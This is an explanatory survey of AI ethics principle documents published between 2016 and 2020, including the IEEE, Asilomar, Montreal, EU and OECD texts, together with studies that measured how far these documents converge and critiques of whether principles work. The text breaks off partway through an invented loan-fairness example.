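# AI ethics principles and guidelines, 2016–2020

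## What the documents say and how they were made

AI ethics principles are general values or rules for developing and using artificial intelligence, such as that systems should be safe, that they should treat people fairly, and that somebody should answer for the harm they cause. Between 2016 and 2020, companies, governments, professional bodies and campaign groups published well over eighty documents setting out such principles. These documents usually have no legal force. Some fit on a single web page, and one runs to nearly 300 pages.

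Many of these documents count as soft law, meaning norms that an organisation or a group of states issues and that no court enforces. One example is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD says its recommendations are "not legally binding but practice accords them great moral force", and it expects a government that signs one to do its utmost to carry it out.

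Much of the vocabulary came from medicine. Principlism is an approach to medical ethics based on four principles. Beneficence is the duty to do good, and non-maleficence is the duty not to do harm. Autonomy requires respect for people's choices, and justice requires sharing benefits and burdens fairly. The American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out the four principles in 1979 without ranking them, so a doctor whose patient refuses a life-saving transfusion has to weigh beneficence against autonomy in that case. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) held that bioethics is the branch of applied ethics that most closely resembles digital ethics. They added a fifth principle for AI, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how does it work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?).

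### From robot rules to AI principles

A British set of rules for robotics predates the wave by five years. In September 2010 two UK research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its arts and humanities counterpart, brought about 25 people to the New Forest to discuss robots. *Can robots be Three Laws safe?* (Winfield, 2010) traces the meeting to a discussion on the EPSRC's Societal Issues Panel in November 2009. The group put five rules online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published them in *Principles of robotics* (2017). Under these rules, nobody should design robots mainly as weapons, except for national security. Robots should comply with existing law, including privacy law, and should be safe and secure products. Their makers should not use the illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users, and it should be possible to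 find out who is responsible for any robot.

The group wrote these rules for people, whereas Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics bind the robots themselves. The drafters thought Asimov's approach was a mistake because they saw a robot as a tool and held that responsibility lies with the people who design, sell and use it. They did not intend the rules as "hard-and-fast laws". They wanted public trust, and worried that if roboticists ignored irresponsible colleagues, they could end up like the scientists working on genetically modified crops, whom the press no longer believed.

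Engineers and researchers started the main wave of principles. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held an AI conference in Puerto Rico in 2015. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER 2017) reported that the institute held a sequel at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The IEEE, the engineers' professional body, launched its own initiative in April 2016 and published a first draft that December. The University of Montreal followed with a public forum in November 2017. During 2018 an ethics group advising the European Commission, a committee of the UK House of Lords and companies including Google and SAP all issued principles. Between March and June 2019 the IEEE finished its text, the EU's expert group published its guidelines, the OECD countries adopted their principles, a group of Chinese institutions issued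 the Beijing AI Principles and the G20 leaders welcomed principles taken from the OECD's. To help put principles into practice, the OECD opened an online policy observatory in February 2020, and the EU group delivered a final self-assessment checklist that July.

The issuers' stated reasons often concern trust. Newman (2017), in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, explained that the IEEE wanted to "move beyond both the fear and the uncritical admiration" of the technology and to show that attention to ethics would help innovation. The OECD's governments called the trustworthiness of AI systems a key factor in their adoption. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described public bodies responding to fears about lost jobs, malicious use, unaccountable systems and bias by appointing expert committees, which then wrote principles.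 They also saw a strong interest among the issuers in shaping AI ethics to suit their own priorities. The two explanations are compatible, since an organisation that wants people to trust a technology generally also wants them to use it. The robotics group in the New Forest had been quite open about that.

Nearly all the early documents came from Western countries or international bodies. Floridi and Cowls acknowledged this about the six sets they compared, and named China as a perspective of particular interest. The Beijing AI Principles appeared on 25 May 2019, three days after the OECD's. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute with government backing, published them together with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The fifteen principles cover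 research and development, use, and governance, and include no means of enforcement. Most resemble those in Western lists (do good, control risks, respect privacy, reduce bias), but a few are more distinctive. The drafters urged caution in promoting applications that could have a huge effect on employment, called for international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race", and wanted continuing research into the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence (systems that match or exceed human abilities in all areas).

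### IEEE: *Ethically Aligned Design*

The IEEE has over 420,000 members and a standards association, which developed the Wi-Fi standards, so it could turn values into technical specifications in a way few other issuers could. Its *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) was a draft for public comment, written by more than a hundred people. In a Robohub post also titled *Ethically Aligned Design*, a co-chair of the committee on general principles recalls a very demanding timetable, with most meetings by phone and one face to face in The Hague. The draft drew over 200 pages of comments. A second draft in December 2017 added five sections and drew over 300 pages more. Both drafts offered only "candidate recommendations" because the drafters were still arguing over the options.

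The first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, has eleven chapters and eight general principles: human rights, well-being, data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. It is written for academics, engineers, policy makers and manufacturers. The principles assign duties particularly to the "creators" who design and make systems and the "operators" who run them. An engineer is supposed to find the relevant principle, read the chapters that elaborate on it, and compare a planned product with the issues and recommendations there. The IEEE calls this a simple form of impact assessment.

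Some of the principles are very demanding. The accountability principle requires creators and operators to provide "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made", which nobody knew how to do for a large neural network in 2019. The recommendations are less demanding. Those on human rights, for instance, are to establish oversight bodies and to keep systems always subordinate to human judgment.

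The IEEE's 2016 draft had sections on the safety of superintelligence and on autonomous weapons, probably the two subjects its contributors would have found hardest to agree on. Neither section is in the first edition. The IEEE attributed the omission to "timing reasons" and said the chapters might appear later, once they had passed review.

The IEEE's book uses the wording of a technical standard ("shall be created and operated") but is not binding. The governing board of the IEEE's standards association endorsed it and offered it to governments, businesses and the public "for consideration and guidance", though a notice at the front says the views are those of the contributors and not necessarily the IEEE's. The IEEE pursued firmer requirements through two offshoots: the P7000 series, made up of fourteen standards projects on matters such as transparency, data privacy and algorithmic bias,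 and a programme to certify organisations' processes. A company can claim conformity with a finished standard, and a buyer can require it in a contract, but both are harder to do with a principle such as "well-being". The IEEE published the first standard in the series, a process for handling ethical concerns during design, in 2021.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is much shorter than the IEEE's document. It consists of 23 principles, most of them one sentence long, under three headings. Five concern research, including its goals and funding. Thirteen come under "Ethics and Values" and cover topics such as safety, privacy, human control and the sharing of benefits. The last five deal with "Longer-term Issues".

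The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar principles were drafted. The institute's staff reviewed existing reports on AI's opportunities and threats, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and shortened it by looking for overlap. They surveyed the conference participants in advance and revised the list heavily. At the meeting, small groups discussed the list and proposed new principles, as well as sometimes several competing versions of the same principle. A final survey then measured support for each version. The published list contains only principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

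That threshold was demanding, but only leaders from academia and industry voted, not the general public. The rule also favoured loose wording, because a more precise version was dropped if more than a tenth of the participants did not support it. Even those who signed could interpret the same principle differently. Principle 19, "Capability Caution", advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it as a scientist but was bothered by the hint that superhuman AI might be close, which Weld considered a distraction from job loss and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the same sentence as a reason to assume that AI will become maximally capable and to prepare for that.

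The list differs from most of its successors on long-term risk. Principle 21 calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Principle 22, on recursive self-improvement, calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems that improve or copy themselves and so grow rapidly in quality or number. Principle 23 says that superintelligence should serve all of humanity and not one state or organisation. The list also covers two kinds of race. Principle 18, placed under "Ethics and Values" as a present concern, opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Principle 5, under research, says that teams developing AI should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety.

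Anyone may sign the document, and 5,720 people have. It provides for no other action, so there is no body to receive complaints, no reporting, and no procedure for removing a signatory who ignores the text.

### The Montreal Declaration

The organisers of the Montreal Declaration included people who had been left out at Asilomar. The University of Montreal presented a preliminary text at its Forum on the Socially Responsible Development of AI in November 2017, then consulted more than 500 citizens, experts and others over much of the following year. In workshops, participants discussed what the draft would require in imagined near-future situations in fields such as health care, education and policing. The final declaration came out in December 2018.

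The consultation changed the preliminary version's seven values (well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility) into ten principles, each with a handful of more specific clauses. Equity, solidarity and the inclusion of diversity replaced justice, and prudence and sustainable development were added. The preliminary wording that Floridi and Cowls quote is clearly linked to medical ethics, as AI should "promote the autonomy of all human beings" and "promote justice". It also went beyond the medical model by promoting the well-being of "all sentient creatures", which includes animals.

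The declaration is meant for any person, organisation or company that wants to take part in developing AI responsibly, including those who write rules for it and those who want to object to a project. Signing is also voluntary, and no one checks on the signatories. Consultation gave the declaration a better claim than Asilomar's list to speak for the public, or at least for the people who attended the workshops in Quebec, but did not make it more binding.

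### The EU expert group's guidelines

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The group was formally independent, so its text was advice to the Commission, not Commission policy. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) went out for consultation on 18 December, with a note that it did not commit individual members on specific points. The consultation drew more than 500 comments. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the experts also met representatives of the member states before delivering a revised version in March 2019.

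The draft EU guidelines contained the four principles of medical ethics plus explicability, the same five that Floridi, a member of the group, had already proposed elsewhere. The final version, published on 8 April 2019, has four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Beneficence is no longer a separate principle, though the well-being of society and the environment is still included as a lower-level requirement. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) found the final framework more streamlined than the draft's, with more guidance on what to do when ethical requirements conflict.

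According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines, written by experts, concentrate on ethics and robustness and leave the law to other texts. They are meant for everyone who develops, deploys, uses or is affected by AI, and compliance is voluntary. The three chapters move from principles to seven requirements to a list of questions. No other principles document of the period from a comparable body goes as far in connecting a value with a working procedure.

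The top-level principle of autonomy is that people who interact with an AI system must be able to keep full and effective control over their own lives. The requirement derived from it is "human agency and oversight". In the wording of SCL's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a notice from the UK's Society for Computers and Law, systems should not "decrease, limit or misguide human autonomy". The experts name three arrangements for oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a human on the loop, a person takes part in the design and monitors the system as it runs. With a human in command, a person oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when and whether to use it.

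The questions at the bottom are for the people who build or deploy a system. Have they considered what level of human control suits this use? Have they taken precautions against users relying too much on the system? Is there a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting an operation?

An engineer can act on the last of those, because it turns the general duty to respect autonomy into a component that a product either has or lacks. But the experts do not specify which uses need a human in the loop and which need only a human on the loop, how much reliance is too much, or how quickly the stop button has to work. The list has no pass mark, and the organisation that fills it in also judges the answers.

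The experts regarded the list as provisional. Organisations tested it from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and gave feedback through a survey, interviews and an online forum. The group then rewrote it as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI of July 2020, which is still a self-assessment and exists as a document and a prototype web tool.

### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD's principles, unlike the other four documents, are the work of governments. The organisation's committee on digital policy decided in May 2018 to convene an expert group of more than 50 people from government, business, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris and once each at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in Dubai. The officials on the committee then turned the group's conclusions into a legal instrument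 and approved it in March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. The OECD (2019) announced 42 adhering countries, including its 36 members and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

The document has two halves. The first contains five principles for "AI actors", meaning the organisations and individuals that play an active part in a system's life, including those that deploy or operate it:

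- AI should benefit people and the planet, through growth that leaves no group out
- those who build and run it should respect human rights, democratic values and fairness
- they should be open about their systems and help people to understand the results
- the systems should work reliably and safely, even under misuse that someone could have foreseen
- the actors should answer for how their systems work

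The second half contains five recommendations to governments, on research funding, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. Under these recommendations, governments should invest in AI and encourage competition while securing a fair transition for workers whom AI displaces.

The principles are more specific than Asilomar's in places. For example, people harmed by a system's decision should be able to challenge it, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. But under four of the five headings, the duties of AI actors are qualified by a phrase saying that measures should fit the context and be consistent with the state of the art. Forty-two governments probably could not have agreed on much without such a phrase, but a company can use it to justify doing less, since the company will usually be the first to judge what its context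 permits.

Enforcement consists of reporting and peer pressure. The ministers told the committee to develop practical guidance, monitor implementation and report back within five years. The OECD defended this approach by pointing to its privacy guidelines, which are also non-binding but underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. Five days before the OECD's vote, the foreign ministers of the Council of Europe had already agreed to study the feasibility of a firmer instrument, a legal framework for AI (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

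The G20 endorsed the OECD's principles at Osaka in June 2019, extending them to countries outside the OECD, including China. In a later update to *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) points out that China agreed through the G20 only to the five principles and not to the rest of the OECD text. Bryson, who helped to write the British robotics rules, also maintains that the five principles are the same as those rules in a slightly different order. The two sets closely resemble each other on safety, transparency and accountability, but much less so elsewhere, since the robotics rules do not address inclusive growth or inequality and the OECD's principles do not address weapons.

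Unlike the Asilomar list, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has kept changing. In November 2023, ministers' delegates broadened its definition of AI systems to cover generative AI. Amendments in May 2024 added disinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The revised text on explanation has a fuller list of what actors should disclose, including the sources of a system's data, but they need to disclose it only "where feasible and useful".

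## What studies of the documents found

By early 2018, organisations were publishing AI principles faster than most people in the field could read them. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), Fjeld, a Harvard researcher, recalled collecting them in browser tabs and printouts and wondering how similar their "recurring vocabulary" really was. Several research groups tried to find out, usually through content analysis, in which a researcher tags passages of text with codes (short labels such as "privacy" or "harm"), groups the codes into themes, and counts the documents that contain each theme. Most of these studies reported convergence, meaning that many documents name the same principles, though the issuers may not mean the same thing by them.

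### How 84 documents became eleven principles

No index of AI guidelines existed in 2019, so Jobin and colleagues built their own collection. They found 27 suitable documents through four web pages that listed AI principles. They then ran six Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", logged out and in private browsing mode to limit the effect of their search history. The first 30 results of each search led to 13 more documents, and results 31 to 200 led to another 15. They found 17 more through references in the documents they already had, and added 12 recent ones while watching the field until 23 April 2019. Of the 84 documents in the final collection, 88% appeared after 2016.

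One researcher then attached 3,457 codes to the texts, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted the codes into thirteen categories and merged two of those into others, leaving eleven. The team drew the codes from the documents but relied on the literature of moral philosophy for the categories, so a software company's web page can count as "non-maleficence" without containing the word.

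| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Terms counted under it include |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, communication, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, inclusion, non-discrimination, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, precaution, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
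| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

Jobin and colleagues found no principle that appears in all 84 documents they reviewed, but they reported convergence on five that each appear in more than half: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy. References to non-maleficence outnumber those to beneficence by about 1.5 to 1. They suggested that this is because people tend to give bad things more weight than good ones. Another explanation is that non-maleficence includes safety and security, which almost any engineering company would mention whether or not it had thought much about ethics.

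### One word, several meanings

Jobin and colleagues found that issuers who named the same principle often wanted different things. The issuers differed in four ways: how they interpreted a principle, why they thought it mattered, how they wanted it put into practice, and which issues, fields or people they applied it to.

Issuers differ in all four ways on transparency, the most common principle. Some want developers to disclose source code, while others ask about the use of data, the limitations of a system, or the money invested in it. Most value transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, but some give legal reasons, some hope to win trust, and a few connect it with democracy. Some apply it to automated decisions and others to the way people interact with machines. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly propose audits, while companies mostly propose technical solutions.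 The total of 73 counts all their documents together, whatever they mean by transparency and however they propose to achieve it.

Issuers rarely define responsibility, and they assign it variously to developers, designers, institutions and the whole industry. They also disagree on whether an AI system could be accountable in the way a person is. Several companies want the public to trust AI more, but one issuer warns against trusting it too much. Principles can also conflict in practice. Larger and more diverse datasets may help to remove bias, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. An issuer can endorse both fairness and privacy, and be counted under both, without deciding what to do when they conflict. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, later based a broader argument on the idea that agreement on wording can hide conflict.

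Counting documents also gives each one the same weight, regardless of length. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, measured the length of 21 guidelines and found that Microsoft's had 75 words and the first edition of the IEEE's had 108,092.

### Two different lists of five

Floridi and Cowls looked for recent documents about AI's effect on society as a whole, from reputable organisations of at least national scope, and chose six: the Asilomar principles, the preliminary Montreal Declaration, the IEEE's second draft, a statement by a European Commission ethics group, a code proposed by a House of Lords committee, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, academics and civil society groups. They found 47 principles in the six documents and reported that all of them fit under beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability.

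How well the 47 principles fit Floridi and Cowls's five depends partly on what they counted. They left out Asilomar's five research principles because these concern the practicalities of developing AI in academia and industry. They also used only three of the Partnership on AI's eight tenets, since the rest include aims for the organisation itself. One omitted Asilomar principle was that rival teams should cooperate and not cut corners on safety, which seems at least as ethical as the principle they kept against an arms race in weapons. Even after the cuts, 18 of the 47 principles come from Asilomar. By Floridi and Cowls's own assessment, the IEEE draft covers only three of the five principles and the Partnership's tenets cover four.

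Only justice and non-maleficence appear under the same names in both lists of five principles. Beneficence appears in 41 documents and autonomy in 34, below the 43 needed for Jobin's "more than half", yet both are core principles for Floridi and Cowls. Privacy passes that threshold with 47, but Floridi and Cowls treat it as part of non-maleficence because they see invading someone's privacy as a way of harming them. They also place dignity and sustainability under beneficence, and solidarity under justice. Grouping Jobin's categories in roughly the same way gives the following result.

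| Floridi and Cowls's principle | Jobin's categories that fall under it | Documents (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicability | transparency, responsibility | 73 to 84 |
| Justice | justice and fairness, solidarity | 68 to 74 |
| Non-maleficence | non-maleficence, privacy | 60 to 84 |
| Beneficence | beneficence, sustainability, dignity | 41 to 68 |
| Autonomy | freedom and autonomy | 34 |

The totals do not show how often two categories occur in the same document, so the lower figures are based on the most possible overlap and the higher ones on the least. If mentions of sustainability or dignity counted as beneficence, it would appear in more than half of the documents as long as two mentioned either one without mentioning beneficence, so its exclusion from Jobin's five is nearly accidental. Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, repeated the count on 116 documents and found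 beneficence in 58, again short of a majority, this time by one document.

Autonomy, by contrast, stays at around 40% in both counts, and no obvious regrouping raises that figure. Floridi and Cowls found it explicitly in four of their six documents. The difference is partly due to their sample and may also be due to their definition, which includes the idea that people should decide which decisions to hand over to machines and be able to take them back. Jobin's list of terms for autonomy contains neither "control" nor "oversight". The low count does not make autonomy unimportant, since Floridi and Cowls wanted a framework for policy and not just a ranking by frequency, but its place among the five owes more to medical ethics than to how often issuers mention it.

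### Is explicability a separate principle?

All six documents that Floridi and Cowls studied include, in some form, the principle that people should be able to understand AI decisions or hold someone to account for them. Floridi and Cowls argued that this principle enables the other four. People cannot tell whether a system does good or harm unless they understand what it does. They also cannot sensibly delegate a decision to it without knowing how it would decide, or get justice after a bad outcome without knowing who is responsible.

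In a well-known medical example, Caruana and colleagues (2015) revisited a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The model had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true in the training data because hospitals had given them especially aggressive intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the people who most needed that care. Doctors can catch this mistake if they can inspect the model, but otherwise they can't know how many similar mistakes it contains.

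Several philosophers accept all of this and still deny that explicability is a principle. Ursin and colleagues (2022), writing about radiology, derived it from the original four principles, arguing that avoiding harm requires human oversight, respect for autonomy requires informed consent, and justice requires that patients can understand and appeal against a decision. Cortese and colleagues (2022) argued that explicability is not a principle in itself because it always depends on other principles. Floridi had once held a similar view. In an earlier paper quoted by Jobin and colleagues, he and Turilli described transparency as a "proethical condition" that enables or impairs other principles. Loi and colleagues (2020) had the opposite objection, and wanted to add control, transparency and accountability as three separate principles.

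One defence of explicability is that principles in medical ethics are meant to connect general theories to particular decisions, not to be the foundations of morality. Explicability can serve as such a principle because doctors and developers can use it to work out what the other four principles require of an opaque machine. A critic can reply that doctors often cannot explain their own hunches either, so the new principle would either hold machines to a stricter standard than doctors or apply to all of medicine. A defender can answer that other people can examine the training and institutions that shape a doctor's judgment.

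People who see explicability as a principle in its own right and people who see it only as a means to the other principles would ask a hospital to do the same things in most cases. They would be more likely to disagree about an opaque system that has done very well in trials. Good evidence that the system helps patients removes much of the reason to insist on explicability if it is only a means. If it is a principle in its own right, some reason remains, and the hospital has to weigh that reason against the lives saved.

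### Who issued the documents

Jobin and colleagues found 19 documents from private companies and 18 from government agencies. Academic and research institutions issued nine, intergovernmental or supranational bodies eight, non-profits seven, professional and scientific societies seven, and private-sector alliances four. A research alliance, a science foundation, a federation of trade unions and a political party issued one each. Four documents came from more than one type of issuer, and another four did not fit any type.

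The United States and the United Kingdom account for 34 of the 84 documents. EU institutions and the other EU member states account for 19, and Japan for four. Africa and South America have none except through international bodies. "The global south is missing in the landscape", Jobin said in Science|Business' *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019).

Some of that gap may come from the search. Jobin and colleagues included documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, so they could include a Chinese or Portuguese text only if it had been translated. They found no documents from China, and the Beijing AI Principles appeared a month after their search ended. Ienca and Vayena, who added Spanish and Dutch, found three Chinese documents and one each from Russia and Mexico, but still none from Africa or South America. Many African governments publish in English or French, so language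 doesn't explain the African gap well, and the shortage there was probably real.

The 84 documents are also not fully independent of one another. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, appears three times in Jobin's list, and the IEEE, IBM, Intel and Microsoft appear twice each. The list also includes Floridi, Cowls and colleagues' *AI4People* (2018), the report of a European forum on AI and society. This report introduced the five-principle framework and derived it from the same six documents that Floridi and Cowls analysed in 2019. All six are in Jobin's list too, so their contents count twice, once directly and once through *AI4People*.

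Some of the same people also worked on several of the documents and on the studies of them. Floridi chaired AI4People, Cowls was its rapporteur, and Floridi also sat on the EU's expert group. Floridi and Cowls, who disclosed these roles, report that the expert group largely adopted the AI4People framework and then influenced the OECD. Effy Vayena co-wrote the AI4People report and also the Jobin study, which analysed that report among other documents. This overlap is not improper in a small field, but it makes the agreement between documents weaker evidence that separate groups reached the same conclusions. Where the EU's list resembles Floridi's, the most likely reason is that the EU group read his.

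Chinese academic writing also refers to European guidelines. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2022), a study of this literature, found 110 works that refer to ethical guidelines. The EU expert group's guidelines appear in 40 of them, Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics in 37, and the Chinese government's governance principles in 21.

### What the documents left out

Hagendorff focused more on what the guidelines left out. He counted an issue as covered only if a document discussed it in at least a paragraph, unless the whole document consisted of brief mentions. This test is stricter than searching for a word. Accountability, privacy and fairness were the most widely covered issues, each in 17 of the 21 guidelines. Seven covered human autonomy.

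Hagendorff noticed that the most popular issues are those for which engineers have developed, or could develop, technical fixes. Companies can release software that measures bias in a dataset, for example, but there is no comparable tool for the social effects of a business model. This fits with Jobin's finding that companies prefer technical solutions. Hagendorff also connected the pattern with a "male" ethics of justice, as opposed to an ethics of care, noting that women made up only 37.1% of the named authors. That part of the argument is weak because the main exception to the pattern, AI Now, is both led by women and devoted to studying AI's social effects, and 21 documents are too few to show which of these explains the difference.

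The guidelines rarely or never covered several topics. Only AI Now's 2018 report discussed the less visible burdens of AI, such as energy use and low-paid work labeling data. Two guidelines covered whistleblower protection. Hardly any dealt with political abuse through automated propaganda or deepfakes, and none discussed industry funding for university research. Only the Montreal Declaration addressed democratic control of AI systems.

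A minority of the guidelines in Hagendorff's sample address long-term risk. Hagendorff mistakenly wrote that none discusses existential threats or a malevolent artificial general intelligence, and speculated that this was because technical experts find the idea of such a system rather absurd. The sample includes the Asilomar principles, which call for planning against existential risks; the Beijing principles, which call for research into the risks of superintelligence; and the IEEE's 2016 draft, which has a section on the subject.

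Whether a principle seems neglected can depend on how a study groups principles. Jobin counted solidarity in six of 84 documents. Hagendorff counted it in ten of 21, because Hagendorff grouped it with inclusion, which Jobin put under justice.

### Later and larger reviews

Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, compared 36 prominent documents and found a growing consensus around eight themes: fairness, transparency, privacy, safety, accountability, promoting human values, keeping people in control of the technology, and the professional responsibility of those who build it. Within these themes they distinguished 47 principles. Floridi and Cowls's total is also 47, but this is a coincidence. They counted the principles as six issuers had written them, whereas Fjeld and colleagues identified ideas that recurred across the 36 documents. Human control and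 professional responsibility are full themes here but have no row of their own in Jobin's table.

Ienca and Vayena wrote their follow-up for a Council of Europe committee on AI and left out documents from intergovernmental bodies such as the OECD. They found that publication peaked in 2018 and fell in 2019. The ranking of principles by frequency barely changed from the first study, with transparency in 101 of 116 documents, privacy in 74 and solidarity in 10. They also used software to compare regions, and found that documents from Council of Europe countries mentioned solidarity and trust more often than those from the rest of the world. Mentions of privacy and fairness varied least between regions. The software counted a theme as present if it found a single matching word, so the comparison mainly shows differences in vocabulary.

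The largest review is Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues' *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), which covers 200 documents and identifies 17 principles. According to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, the documents date from 2014 to 2022 and come from 37 countries, and the researchers worked in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI* reports that South America, Africa and Oceania were still under-represented, and that most guidelines neither suggested practical methods nor called for binding rules. Very few valued truthfulness, intellectual property or children's rights, all of which became much more prominent once chatbots and image generators were widely used.

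Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, compared ten reviews published between 2018 and 2024, each of which found convergence on three to ten principles. Papademas and colleagues list autonomy among the six leading principles in the review by Corrêa and colleagues, though it was not in Jobin's top five. That category also includes freedom, democratic values and technological sovereignty, so it could cover both a patient's right to refuse an automated diagnosis and a government's wish for a domestic AI industry.

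Papademas and colleagues took the seven most frequent principles across the ten reviews and found that they largely match the EU expert group's seven requirements. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the reviews cover many of the same documents and some share categories. Ienca and Vayena, for example, sorted their material into Jobin's eleven principles from the start. Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, whose 2024 review is one of the ten, found eight of the eleven in 93 academic articles on auditing AI. They added the other three, sustainability, dignity and solidarity, for completeness, although none of the articles explicitly mentioned them.

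## Arguments over whether principles can work

Most reviews found that the issuers of AI principles agree, at least in vocabulary. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that this agreement would do little by itself to change how companies build and use AI. He compared AI development with medicine, from which many of the documents borrowed. The four principles of medical ethics have clearly influenced doctors, but Mittelstadt thought they depended on four features of medicine that AI development lacks: common aims backed by duties to patients, a long professional history, tested methods for applying principles, and accountability when someone ignores them.

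### What medicine has that AI development lacks

Doctors and patients may disagree about a treatment, but both want the patient to get better. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first, so two doctors who weigh autonomy against beneficence differently are still trying to help the same person. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. A company that sells a sentencing tool to a court owes its main duty to its shareholders, and the defendant is not its customer. Mittelstadt concluded that balancing principles, a cooperative task in medicine, becomes a competition between interests in AI. Surveys reported in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) support this, showing that developers generally understand at least some of the ethical implications of their work but feel pressure to put performance and innovation first.

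The medical profession also has a detailed idea of what a good doctor does, which it has revised after its failures. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, stressed professional conduct and a paternalistic duty to do good, while later versions gave patients' choices more weight. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared record of what counts as negligence. They may never meet the people their systems harm, and it is often impossible to trace a harm to one person's decision. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes a 2023 survey of AI engineers and lawmakers in 20 countries, which found that the common principles were widely recognized but few practitioners had any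 formal education in ethics.

Even in hospitals, high-level principles rarely come up explicitly. Doctors mostly rely on institutional policies and precedents that ethics committees, professional societies and licensing boards have developed over many years. For AI, somebody has to turn a principle into a norm for a particular field, and then into requirements for a particular system. Mittelstadt pointed out that each step involves a new moral choice, which agreement on the original principle does not justify. People who all value privacy can still disagree about whether a hospital may train a model on old patient records. Methods for building values into technology exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities. These methods bring values and affected people into the design process, but they take time and money and cannot guarantee that the finished product reflects those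 values.

Finally, a patient can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. Most software engineers don't need a licence, so the IEEE and the ACM, another large computing association, can do little more than expel a member, who can then carry on working. In 2019, Mittelstadt found no comparable sanctions for AI developers outside areas such as data protection. A company could therefore sign a set of principles and immediately improve its reputation, without risking a penalty for breaking them.

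### How rival systems can all be "fair"

Mittelstadt described fairness and dignity as "essentially contested concepts", a term the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in the 1950s. People can reasonably disagree about what such a concept requires because their interpretations depend on their wider moral and political beliefs. A more precise definition does not settle the disagreement, because people also disagree about which definition to use.

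In a simplified, invented example, a bank receives loan applications from 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, and it can predict repayment perfectly. Sixty people in group A and 30 in group B would repay, perhaps because wages in group B are lower.

One developer builds a system that lends to everyone who would repay and to nobody else, so it approves 60 people in group A and 30 in group B, twice the approval rate for group A. The developer calls this fair because every applicant faces the same standard. A second developer thinks this penalises group B for its low wages, and builds a system that approves 45 people from each group. The bank still makes 90 loans, but it now refuses 15 of the 60 people in group A who would have repaid and none of those in group B, and it lends to 15 people in group B who will default.

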